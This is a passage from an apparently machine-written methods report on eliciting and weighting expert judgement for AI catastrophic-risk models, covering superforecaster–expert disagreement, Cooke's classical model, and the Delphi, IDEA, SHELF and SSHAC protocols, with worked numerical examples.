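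The groups also start from different evidence. Superforecasters usually ask how often similar events have happened. In the tournament, teams most often put the historical rate of diseases that kill over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. This implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100, which most forecasters lowered because medicine has improved. The success of the no-change and trend rules supports using past rates. Many sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also distrusted long theoretical arguments. An argument with five steps, each 80% likely to hold, has only a 33% chance of holding as a whole.

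The experts answer that a historical rate can't reflect a technology that didn't exist. Three years before AI earned a gold medal in mathematics, superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3%. The worried group also draws on history, noting that the arrival of humans drove many large mammals to extinction. Righetti warned his reviewers that multiplying the probabilities of the steps can make a risk look too small if people forget that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

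Experts know more about their subject, which may explain their better forecasts of AI test results. But in the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group, and both sides could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance of the arguments explains little of their disagreement. AI experts also don't necessarily know much about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. His respondents fell into two camps, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent, so a panel's median depends heavily on how many of each it contains.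 In the wet-lab forecasts, virologists made the largest errors about beginners.

Skill with small probabilities may matter most for extinction. An expert who says 1% to mean "very unlikely" gives an answer 100 times too high if their considered view is 0.01%. Superforecasters have more practice with such distinctions, which would help explain why the two groups gave similar answers about particular biological attacks but very different ones about extinction. But a forecast of 0.012% means that fewer than one in 8,000 centuries like this one would end in extinction by disease. It is hard to see what evidence could justify such precision when the forecasters disagreed about how difficult it would be to make a sufficiently lethal virus.

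A team can reduce this last problem by giving both groups familiar comparisons. Righetti's instructions listed several, from a pandemic the size of swine flu (one in 20 a year) to being struck by lightning (one in a million). If an expert's answer falls sharply after seeing the list, the expert probably didn't mean the first answer literally.

For biology, selection and small probabilities seem to explain the results best. For AI, the choice between relying on historical rates and relying on theoretical arguments probably matters more, because the gap remained after weeks of work by people who understood both.

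### What a forecasting record can't settle

Suppose one group gives each of 300 independent disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none happens. The first group's forecasts look wrong, because if they were right, the chance of no disasters would have been only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). Telling 0.1% from 0.01% in the same way would take about 3,000 possible disasters. No tournament can include that many independent catastrophes, and if humans went extinct, no one could score the forecasts.

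The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The experts' better forecasts of AI test scores are evidence about AI progress, but they don't show that the experts were right about extinction. More of the tournament's questions, and most of those from the adversarial collaboration, will resolve in 2030. Even if one side does much better on them, the institute considers it an open question how far to trust that side's forecasts for 2100.

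### Which answer to use for each node

Most nodes in a risk model are easier than extinction, and the team can choose according to the evidence available.

| Type of node | Example | Main estimate | Role of the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long record or close comparison exists | Deaths in an epidemic | The record or its trend, adjusted by superforecasters or statisticians for stated reasons | Domain experts say whether the record still applies |
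| The mechanism matters most and the record is out of date | Whether AI removes an obstacle in the laboratory | Domain experts and AI testers, for a stated level of capability | Superforecasters look for past cases in which similar help changed the result |
| The record is thin and people's behaviour matters | Attempts per million people a year | Both groups, separately | Each reviews the other's comparisons |
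| No record exists and the mechanism is disputed | Extinction caused by AI | No single estimate | The team runs the model with each group's answer and reports both results |

The second row is a judgement based on limited evidence. Experts did better than generalist forecasters on AI tests and worse on climate technology, so the team should replace the experts' estimates with measurements as soon as it can.

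If the groups' ranges overlap and their reasons are compatible, the team can combine the answers, since the tournament's medians were more accurate than most individuals. Averaging is a poor choice when the answers are very far apart. The final medians in the adversarial collaboration were 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average is 10% and their geometric mean is 1.5%, so the choice of formula would change the risk estimate more than sixfold, and neither group believes either number.

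The team should report both results if the choice between them could change a decision. Sometimes it won't. One participant in the collaboration thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If the decision-maker agrees, the team can spend its remaining time on other nodes.

The important disagreement is sometimes within each group rather than between experts and superforecasters. In the survey Righetti drew on, both groups seemed to split in two over whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic. Suppose half of the respondents put the probability at 5% and half at 95%. With Righetti's other baseline values, the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.02% for the first camp and 0.33% for the second. The average is 0.17%, close to his own baseline. A decision-maker who trusts both camps equally can use that figure to calculate expected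 deaths. But the average doesn't show that the risk depends mainly on one question about virology, which a closed panel might be able to answer.

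## Testing and weighting panels with questions of known answer

Before a modelling team averages a panel's answers, it can test how well each expert judges uncertainty. The team asks seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the team knows or will soon learn, and gives more weight to the experts who do well. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. By 2015, analysts had used it in almost 80 commissioned studies, on subjects from volcanoes to bioterrorism.

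### Scoring calibration

For each seed question, an expert gives three values, chosen so that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

After N seed questions, the team calculates s, the share of true answers that fell into each range. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the gap between s and p with a quantity called relative information, which is zero when the two match:

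I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. The team finds it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom:

Calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | 2N × I | Calibration |
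|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

Expert B's ranges are much too narrow, since they should contain about nine of the ten true answers but contain only two. Expert A has the best possible score for ten seed questions, because no other set of whole-number counts is closer to the expected counts. The true chance of doing at least as badly as A is therefore 100%, but the chi-squared formula gives a lower figure because it is only approximate for so few questions.

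Ten seeds are easily enough to identify an expert as bad as B, but smaller faults are harder to detect. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, there is a 15% chance that they will contain at least nine of the ten answers, and a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges have a 26% chance of containing fewer than nine.

### From scores to weights

Two experts can be equally well calibrated even if one gives much wider ranges, so the classical model also scores information, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. For each question, the team finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, then extends it, usually by 10% at each end. If rᵢ is the share of this interval that range i takes up, the expert's information on the question is:

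Information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

The team averages this over all the seeds. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, it can use a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a seed question asks for a number of incidents, and the panel's values run from 10 to 110, so the extended interval runs from 0 to 120. Expert A answers 30, 60 and 90, which divides the interval into four equal parts and scores 0.37. Expert B answers 50, 60 and 70, which scores 1.31. If their averages over all ten seeds are the same, the weights are:

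| | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 99.998% |
| Expert B | 0.000005 | 1.31 | 0.000007 | 0.002% |

B's narrow ranges give B an information score more than three times A's, but A's calibration score is about 160,000 times higher than B's. The information score affects the weights mainly when experts have similar calibration. Suppose expert C gives ranges as narrow as B's, but the true answers fall into C's four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times. C's calibration score is 0.68, so C gets about 75% of the weight and A gets 25%.

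The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off, α. Everyone else's weight is proportional to calibration × information. The team tries different values of α, scores each resulting combination on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the highest calibration × information. With a cut-off, experts maximize their long-run expected score only by stating what they really believe. The cut-off can also remove experts with good scores if the others already supply the same information.

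The team then takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions for each node, not of their 5%, 50% and 95% values. If one expert's range is 10 to 20 and another's is 80 to 90, averaging the ends gives 45 to 55, where neither expects the answer to be. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaging the values gave poorly calibrated results (a calibration score below 0.05) in 18 of 33 studies.

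In a Monte Carlo simulation, the team can apply the weights by using one expert per run and choosing experts with higher weights more often. SaferAI chooses every expert equally often, but a team using the classical model would choose A far more often than B.

### Evidence that weighting helps

The 33 studies date from 2006 to March 2015, and their panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. The best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

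Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, where the score is the product of calibration and information. But Colson and Cooke calculated these scores with the same seeds that set the weights, which favours performance weights. For a fairer test, they set the weights using 80% of the seeds and scored both combinations on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights then scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this happening in at least 26 studies would be about 0.0007, which Colson and Cooke round to 0.001.

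The average improvement fell from a factor of 3.4 with the same seeds to 1.4 with new ones. On new seeds, the performance-weighted combination was twice as informative as the equally weighted one, but its calibration score was about 75% as high. Performance weighting therefore gives narrower ranges with slightly worse calibration, so a team that mainly wants to avoid overconfidence has less to gain from it.

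Two of the studies covered subjects close to those in an AI risk model. The table shows results for the full set of seeds, except in the last column.

| Subject | Experts | Seeds | Calibration, equal weights | Calibration, performance weights | Improvement on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 7 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 1.3 times |
| How people respond to doses of bioterror agents | 12 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 2.0 times |

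In the terrorism study, the expert with the highest combined score had a calibration of only 0.02. When Colson and Cooke used 40% or fewer of that study's seed questions to set performance weights, equal weights did better. Performance weights can also do badly with plenty of seed questions. In a study of surgical procedures, they scored less than half as well as equal weights on new seed questions.

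Using 80% of the seeds to set the weights somewhat favours performance weights. Across splits of all sizes, they did better in 23 studies, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues had earlier found them ahead in 45 of 62 mostly older studies. Combining the two sets and removing overlaps, Colson and Cooke count 54 wins in 73 studies, which is unlikely to be luck. But Cooke helped devise the method and Colson's research centre ran several of the studies, so tests by people with no stake in it would be valuable.

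### The case against weighting

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to weight experts by it. According to *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, the critics think stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. If so, a high score on ten seed questions may reflect luck, or skill at stating ranges, more than knowledge of the subject. A reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objects that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the question.

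Other researchers tested the method by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found that performance weights had a significant advantage across 28 studies, but found none when they extended the analysis to 40.

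Cooke argues that testing by removing one seed question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the weights depend on how well each expert predicted the tosses, both get half, and the combined forecast is 50%. With one tail removed, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the forecast for heads rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the removed tail. Removing a head likewise leaves only 32% for heads. Over ten tosses, the combination looks about a hundred times worse than it is, since (0.32 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰ is about 0.01.

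The bias is real, but the example also supports the critics, because weights that one toss can change this much aren't very reliable. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that removing a single seed can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. They also say that Lin and Cheng's calculations differ substantially from the published results for the same studies, which makes the finding of no advantage hard to interpret.

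The tests on new seeds answer part of Bolger and Rowe's objection, because luck on one set of seeds shouldn't predict success on another. But they only show that performance on some seeds predicts performance on others. A modelling team has to assume that it also predicts performance on the model's nodes, whose true values the team will rarely learn. Hanea and colleagues argue that past performance can be a useful guide, and studied this in a forecasting tournament by grouping the previous year's most accurate participants together. But the tournament's participants ranged from self-taught amateurs to intelligence analysts, and probably differed in skill more than specialists on a single panel do.

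### Writing good seed questions

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, summarise what a good seed question requires. It should draw on the same knowledge as the main questions and have the same format. Experts shouldn't be able to guess the answer easily, but they should be able to judge it reasonably. Questions about future events are better than ones about the past, and at least two people who know the subject should review each question. Most studies use 10 to 15 seed questions.

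In one case study, 58 experts answered 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a reef would find. The researchers could score the answers once the monitoring data came in. A terrorism panel could similarly forecast how many people a country will charge with planning attacks next year, and a suppliers' panel could forecast how many gene synthesis companies will report screening every customer in the next industry survey.

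The reef experts said how confident they were in each range they gave, as SaferAI's experts do. This format seems to reduce overconfidence, but the classical model requires the same percentages from everyone. The team can stretch or shrink each range to a common level of confidence, but this requires an assumption about the shape of the expert's distribution. It is simpler to ask for 5%, 50% and 95% values for both seeds and nodes.

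### Seeds for several panels

A divided model needs separate seed questions for each panel, because a virologist's score on questions about viruses is weak evidence of how well that virologist judges terrorists. Five panels with ten seed questions each need 50 questions. Large divided studies are possible. The World Health Organization spread 72 experts over 134 panels to study foodborne disease.

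The team shouldn't use the scores to decide which panel is better. Information scores depend on the other experts' answers to the same questions, so they aren't strictly comparable between panels. Calibration scores are comparable only if the team adjusts for the number of seeds. Suppose that, for one expert on each of two panels, 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the true answers fall in the four ranges. The expert with 10 seeds scores 0.10, while the expert with 20 scores 0.006 because the extra seeds provide more evidence of the same fault. Cooke's remedy is to use the smaller number of seeds in the formula for both experts. This makes the tests equally strict, but one panel's questions may still be easier.

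A team that divides its model among panels usually doesn't need to compare experts across panels, since it weights each expert only against others on the same panel. If it wants to combine two panels' answers to one node, members of both should answer the same seed questions.

Joint nodes need seeds that mix AI and domain knowledge. An expert can judge the baseline well and still misjudge uplift, as the developers in METR's study did, and seeds about baselines alone wouldn't reveal this. The team should ask experts to estimate results with and without AI, and score the two separately if it has enough seeds of each kind.

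The main sources of seeds about AI each have weaknesses:

| Source | What it tests well | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results that nobody has published yet | Knowledge of what AI systems can do | A good guess at a test score doesn't show that the expert can judge practical help, and some experts may have seen the results |
| Uplift trials under way | Judgement of how much AI helps people | Trials are rare, and one surprising result can decide many answers |
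| Counts of incidents in the coming months | Knowledge of attackers and their targets | The count may change because of new reporting rules, and rarely shows whether attackers used AI |

If a team takes several seeds from one trial, it can penalize an expert several times for the same mistake. All 12 of the questions that Parry and colleagues scored came from the laboratory trial with beginners. Suppose an expert answers ten seeds, four of them about a trial in which AI helped much less than the expert believed. All four true answers fall below the expert's 5% values, and the other six fall within the expert's ranges, three above the expert's medians and three below. The calibration score is 0.008, but it would be 0.68 if the team counted the trial as one seed. The expert made only one mistake, so the team should take no more than one or two seeds from each trial.

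Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before cyber uplift trials begin, and they think these trials are probably the least noisy check on their risk models. They also suggest comparing the models with security companies' records. One model predicts a large rise in a kind of ransomware attack once AI systems master BountyBench, which should be big enough for these companies to notice. But AI and attack rates are both changing quickly, so it would be hard to attribute the rise to a particular level of capability. A correct prediction would also support the model as a whole without showing which experts were right.

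### False estimates as a test of reviewers

When there are too few seeds, a team can test reviewers with false estimates, as Murray and colleagues did. They altered three of the twelve baseline probabilities in a ransomware scenario and wrote reasons to match:

| Step | Team's estimate | False value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
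| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the company's files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle |

Each comment pointed back towards the team's original value. But the team had warned him that the scenario might contain false values, so he was probably more suspicious than an ordinary reviewer.

Murray and colleagues don't report his comments on the nine unaltered estimates, so the result is hard to interpret. If he disputed only the three false values, the chance of picking them at random would be 1 in 220. If he disputed six of the twelve estimates, a random choice would include all three 9% of the time, and if he disputed all twelve, he would be certain to include them.

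Even without false alarms, catching three out of three false values is weak evidence of how often a reviewer would catch others. A reviewer who spots only 37% of false values has a 5% chance of spotting three in a row. If four equally good reviewers each caught three out of three, the same calculation would put the lower limit on their catch rate at 78%.

The test also measures agreement with the modelling team rather than accuracy. The team warned that its sources for all three estimates were weak. A reviewer who has read the same sources could catch every false value and still share the team's errors. The test is therefore a good way to find reviewers who read carefully and know the subject, but a poor basis for weighting them.

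A team that repeats this test should use several reviewers, make some false values only slightly wrong, and record how often each reviewer disputes a genuine value. The team should also correct the false values before anyone uses the model.

### When equal weights are better

Equal weights need no seed questions, and they perform well. In the 33 studies, most individual experts were poorly calibrated, but the equally weighted combination had a calibration score below 0.05 only once, compared with twice for the performance-weighted combination. Averaging different opinions widens the combined range, which offsets much of the individual experts' overconfidence. Hemming and colleagues say that groups of 5 to 12 people usually get most of the benefit.

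A team should normally use equal weights if it has fewer than about ten independent seeds for a panel, or if the seeds don't resemble the nodes. Seeds often won't resemble joint nodes or R, the number of people who attempt an attack. Other measures, such as experts' self-ratings or citation counts, are poor substitutes for seeds, and Hanea and colleagues advise against using them as weights.

Performance weighting helps less when even the best expert is poorly calibrated. On new seed questions, it improved the combined score by an average of 54% when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, but by only 14% when it was below. Colson and Cooke also suggest considering equal weights when performance weights do better on the seed questions used to set them but worse on new ones.

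Performance weights can also give one expert all the weight. This seems to have happened in 12 of the 33 studies, where a common version of the weighted combination had exactly the same scores as the best expert. Relying on one expert may be acceptable for a question about volcanoes, but it is harder to justify when experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers at all. The result would hide that disagreement because one expert did best on ten or so questions about other topics.

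The team should choose its weighting rule before seeing the experts' answers to the nodes. Otherwise it could pick whichever weights give the risk it expected. Users of the classical model commonly agree in advance to use the combination that scores best on the seeds, whether its weights are equal or not. Hemming and colleagues found no guarantee that performance weights would improve an estimate, and think the main value of seeds is in checking the final combination. A team with good seeds can therefore use them for that check even if it weights everyone equally. If the true answers to the seeds keep falling outside the panel's combined 90% ranges, its ranges for the nodes are probably too narrow as well.

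## Running the discussion across disciplines

The way a panel discusses a question also affects its ranges. Experts who never talk can't correct each other's misunderstandings, but in an open debate people may follow whoever speaks first or is most senior. Most elicitation protocols therefore collect private answers before any discussion. They differ mainly in how they handle the disagreement that remains.

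### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts fill in a questionnaire separately, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. The experts never meet, so a large international panel can take part, and they don't know whether an argument came from a professor or a student. The method relies on experts being able to clear up misunderstandings by reading each other's comments. In many Delphi studies, experts give only single values, so a modelling team that needs ranges would have to ask for them as well.

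IDEA, the protocol behind SaferAI's cyber studies, is what Murray and colleagues call a modified Delphi. The letters stand for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and the procedure has five steps:

1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the limits.
2. The facilitator converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence and shows them to the group under code names. An expert who is 60% sure of a range from 70 to 130, with a best guess of 100, gets an 80% range from 60 to 140.
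3. The group discusses what the question means and what the evidence shows. It doesn't have to agree.
4. Each expert privately answers again.
5. The analyst averages the second set of answers.

IDEA is open to anyone who knows enough to understand the questions, but it is designed for groups whose members can all answer the same ones. A team that covers several fields can run it separately for each one. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* describes this approach for African wildlife, with a separate process for each broad group of species. Experts could skip any species or land use they didn't know. The standard procedure has no stage at which separate groups question each other, so a modelling team has to add one.

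### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is designed to produce a single probability distribution that the whole group accepts. A small group of experts reads a file of evidence and then meets with a facilitator, usually in person. Each expert privately writes down a few values, such as the number they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. The facilitator turns these values into probability curves, shows them to the group and asks the experts to explain the differences. The group then agrees on the curve that a "rational impartial observer" would choose after hearing the discussion.

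*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* calls this kind of agreement behavioural combination. In mathematical combination, a formula combines the answers instead. With SHELF, the experts can keep their own opinions while agreeing on what an observer should conclude, but they must know enough about the same subject to judge each other's arguments. For example, a virologist and a police officer might agree on a curve for laboratory success only because the officer deferred to the virologist.

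### SSHAC

The earthquake committee SSHAC designed its process for questions on which specialists hold rival theories. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) explain in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* that poor data often support several interpretations, and that disagreements between experts had led to disputes about how much shaking a plant should be built to withstand.

The process separates people who supply evidence from people who judge it. Resource experts present a dataset or method, including its weaknesses, without arguing for an interpretation. Proponent experts argue for a particular model and answer criticism. Evaluators question both and then build a distribution that covers the whole range of technically defensible views. Participants can change roles during a study but must make clear which one they are taking.

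In larger studies, the work runs through three workshops: one on the important issues and available data, one on rival models, and one on feedback from preliminary results. The committee's original report, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues' *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), defines four levels of study, which rise in complexity and cost:

| Level | How the evaluators work |
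|---|---|
| 1 | A small team works mainly from published data and models |
| 2 | The team also contacts resource and proponent experts |
| 3 | The team questions these experts at workshops, while a peer review panel follows the work |
| 4 | Several evaluators, or small teams of them, each build a model, and a facilitator combines the models |

The original guidance concentrated on level 4. Later guidance from the NRC gives more attention to level 3, based on studies in several countries.

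Separating these roles would help with AI risk, where many of the best-informed people have a stake in the answer. A developer's own testers could serve as resource experts on their results without estimating the risk. Two researchers who disagree about how much AI helps beginners could serve as proponents, while others weigh their arguments.

### Choosing a protocol

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022) note in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that most people who design elicitations have to balance best practice against practical constraints. The table compares the four protocols in their usual forms.

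| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF | SSHAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | About five weeks by email, or a two-day workshop | Often a day or two for a few quantities | Up to several years at levels 3 and 4 |
| Anonymity | Full | Code names for answers, though speakers may know each other | Little | None |
| Remaining disagreement | The organisers report the spread | The analyst averages the answers | The group agrees on one curve | The model includes the alternatives, with weights |
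| Several fields at once | Experts skip questions outside their field | A separate run for each field | Weak, unless each field has its own group | Strong, with a team for each part |

IDEA is a reasonable choice within each panel for most AI risk models that are divided among panels. The team can add SSHAC's roles for the few nodes on which experts hold rival theories, and a meeting wherever one panel passes a variable to another. SHELF suits a narrow node when a decision-maker needs one distribution that the experts will defend together.

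### Whether discussion improves estimates

The Great Barrier Reef study is a useful test of IDEA because researchers could later score participants' answers against monitoring data. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups. After the first round, 18 people withdrew. The table gives medians, and an error score of zero is perfect.

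| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Individual's error | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Group average's error | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Share of true answers inside the group's 80% ranges | 69% | 77% |

Averaging the first answers reduced the error by 0.011, and discussion reduced the groups' error by a further 0.004, so discussion helped less than asking several people. The improvement in the ranges amounts to one more correct answer out of 13.

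When participants changed a best guess, they moved closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time. A group's average improved in only 52% of the cases where it changed, hardly better than chance, yet six of the eight groups became more accurate overall. A few large corrections may explain this. One participant estimated that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish on each short survey of a reef, then realised the mistake and changed the estimate to 0.6. The true number was 0.14. In a group of ten, this correction alone would lower the average by almost six.

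Hemming and colleagues found little sign that people were giving in to the group, since the typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses. But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the questions again. A modelling team can separate the two effects by asking for a revised answer before showing anyone the group's results, then asking again after the discussion.

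The average of all 58 remaining participants was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine. The researchers suggest recruiting 10 to 12 people for each group, because some will drop out. They also advise leaving out the answers of anyone who withdraws. Including those answers made the groups slightly less accurate, probably because people who left had no chance to correct their mistakes.

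Discussion can make experts less certain even as their judgments move closer together. Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017), in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, found this in a study of risks to New Zealand bays. Outside ecology, *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, reports that the protocol has produced accurate predictions of which scientific findings would hold up when repeated. None of these studies tested a discussion between panels from different fields.

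### The dispute over the Swiss earthquake study

PEGASOS, the study of four Swiss nuclear plants, used SSHAC's most elaborate level. In 2005, before the study's report was public, Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, argued that the process handled uncertainty badly and exaggerated the hazard. He offered his own calculations as tests of the results.

Scientists who had worked on the study replied that Klügel misunderstood the role of uncertainty. They also said his tests were only separate hazard calculations with different assumptions, so a different answer didn't show that the study's was wrong. Klügel defended his criticism in *Reply to the comment* (2005), published in *Engineering Geology*.

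The reply about testing is persuasive, because one model can't validate another. But it also applies to PEGASOS, since a careful process can still produce an inaccurate result. The refinement project later dealt with one source of excess uncertainty, the overlap between the ground-motion and site-response groups. That supports part of the complaint about uncertainty but doesn't show that the whole process is unsound.

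A process that includes every defensible view can also let an unlikely one determine the result. Suppose evaluators give 90% of the weight to a model with an annual risk of 0.01% and 10% to a model with a risk of 1%. The average is about 0.11%, and more than 90% of it comes from the less favoured model. The weight given to that model, if it is included at all, matters far more than the details of the other one. The team should report this dependence and look for data that could rule out the less favoured model.

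### What 272 experts can say about a risk model

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 24 risks, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. The surveys took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the panel included professors, policymakers, staff at AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk in banks. Between rounds, everyone saw anonymous comments and charts of the answers.

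The experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or human rights. If organisations took no extra measures against AI risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

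A panel this broad can help a team decide which risks to model first. Weapons and cyberattacks, for example, came near the top for both severity and the experts' overall concern. The mixed group reached consensus far more often on which organisations and people are extremely vulnerable to AI than on which are moderately vulnerable.

But the results can't supply the value of a node in the risk model, because they don't separate the number of attempts from the chance that each one succeeds. The average chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, or about 4.6% a year if the risk is constant. That could mean 0.46 attempts a year with a 10% chance of success, or 4.6 attempts with a 1% chance. A safeguard that stopped half the attempts would halve the risk in both cases, but an AI system that raised the chance of success to 20% would double the risk in the first case and multiply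 it by 20 in the second.

The category also combines state weapons programmes with individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. One expert may have imagined an expensive cyberattack and another a biological weapon. Saeri and colleagues kept the categories broad because finer ones would have overburdened the experts, who also had to rate seven kinds of organisation or person and 14 sectors of the economy.

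The average for weapons and cyberattacks fell nine points, to 12%, if governments and companies made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce AI risks. The study's definition of those efforts was deliberately loose, so the drop doesn't measure the value of any particular safeguard.

The published interval around the 21%, from 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't measure uncertainty about the risk, so a team shouldn't use it as the range for a node in a simulation. The team also shouldn't combine the 18 risks as if they were independent, because a single event could belong to several categories. If each risk had a 10% chance, assuming independence would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their panel for the chance of at least one catastrophe. They also warn that the panel may be unusually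 worried about AI.

### A meeting between two panels

In the theory behind the UK food security system, each panel defers to the other panels on their subjects. Barons and colleagues say that analysts must precisely match what one panel provides to what the next one needs, and may have to build a small model to translate between them. The panels can meet to test this match, but experts in one subject, such as policing, still don't get a vote on another, such as virology.

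The panels should already have agreed on an interface sheet and given private first estimates. About five people from each panel can then meet for two and a half hours:

1. **Each panel explains its number (40 minutes).** A member gives the range, the main evidence, and the facts that would change it most.
2. **The receiving panel restates the number it will use (15 minutes).** This works like the earlier read-back of the definition, but covers how many people the sending panel hands over and what happens to them next.
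3. **Both panels trace one scenario from end to end (50 minutes).** They start with 1,000 people and follow them through every step. At each step, the panel responsible says how many are left and what happened to the rest.
4. **The panels sort their disagreements (25 minutes).** If they disagree about wording, the team changes the sheet. If they disagree about a fact, someone looks it up. If they disagree about a judgement, the team records both views.
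5. **Everyone re-estimates privately (20 minutes).** Each expert answers only for his or her own panel's node, but can add a written note about the other panel's number.

The third step can reveal a missing variable even when both panels have understood the sheet. Suppose the virologists expect 110 of 1,000 science graduates to succeed in the laboratory with AI help, after nine months on average. The policing panel expects police to catch 5% of the remaining plotters each month but assumes the work takes three months, so it expects 86% of the 110, or 94 people, to escape detection. Over nine months, only 63%, or 69 people, would escape.

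The panels can fix this by passing on how long the work takes as well as the number of successes. The trace also shows that an AI system that cut the work from nine months to three would raise the share who escape from 63% to 86%, even if it gave no help with avoiding the police. Righetti's model leaves the share who get past obstacles and the police unchanged when AI becomes available, but faster work is one reason that share might rise.

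### Deference, vague agreement and convergence

Members of a less prestigious field may defer to outsiders on their own subject. If terrorism researchers halve their estimate of attempts because a famous computer scientist finds it implausible, the estimate no longer reflects the knowledge they were recruited for. The team can check for this by comparing how much each panel changed its estimates on the nodes assigned to it and asking the panel to explain any large change.

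Status is also a poor guide to accuracy. In the reef study, neither experience nor self-rated expertise predicted how well people did. When recommending experts, participants named more than twice as many men as women. But when people gave ranges they were 80% confident in, men's ranges typically contained the truth 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women's. The facilitator can ask the less prestigious panel to speak first, and can collect the final estimates in writing.

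Panel members can also agree on a sentence while disagreeing about the quantity it describes. Suppose everyone accepts that "the police would catch most attackers". A virologist may mean 60 out of 100 and a police officer 95, so either 40 attackers or 5 would escape. The facilitator should ask each expert to write down a number before accepting agreement on any statement that contains words such as "most", "rare" or "likely".

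More rounds don't always solve this problem. The Delphi study asked experts who was responsible for addressing risks to the welfare of AI systems. Some thought about harm to the systems and others about harm to people. The researchers left these ratings out of their main charts.

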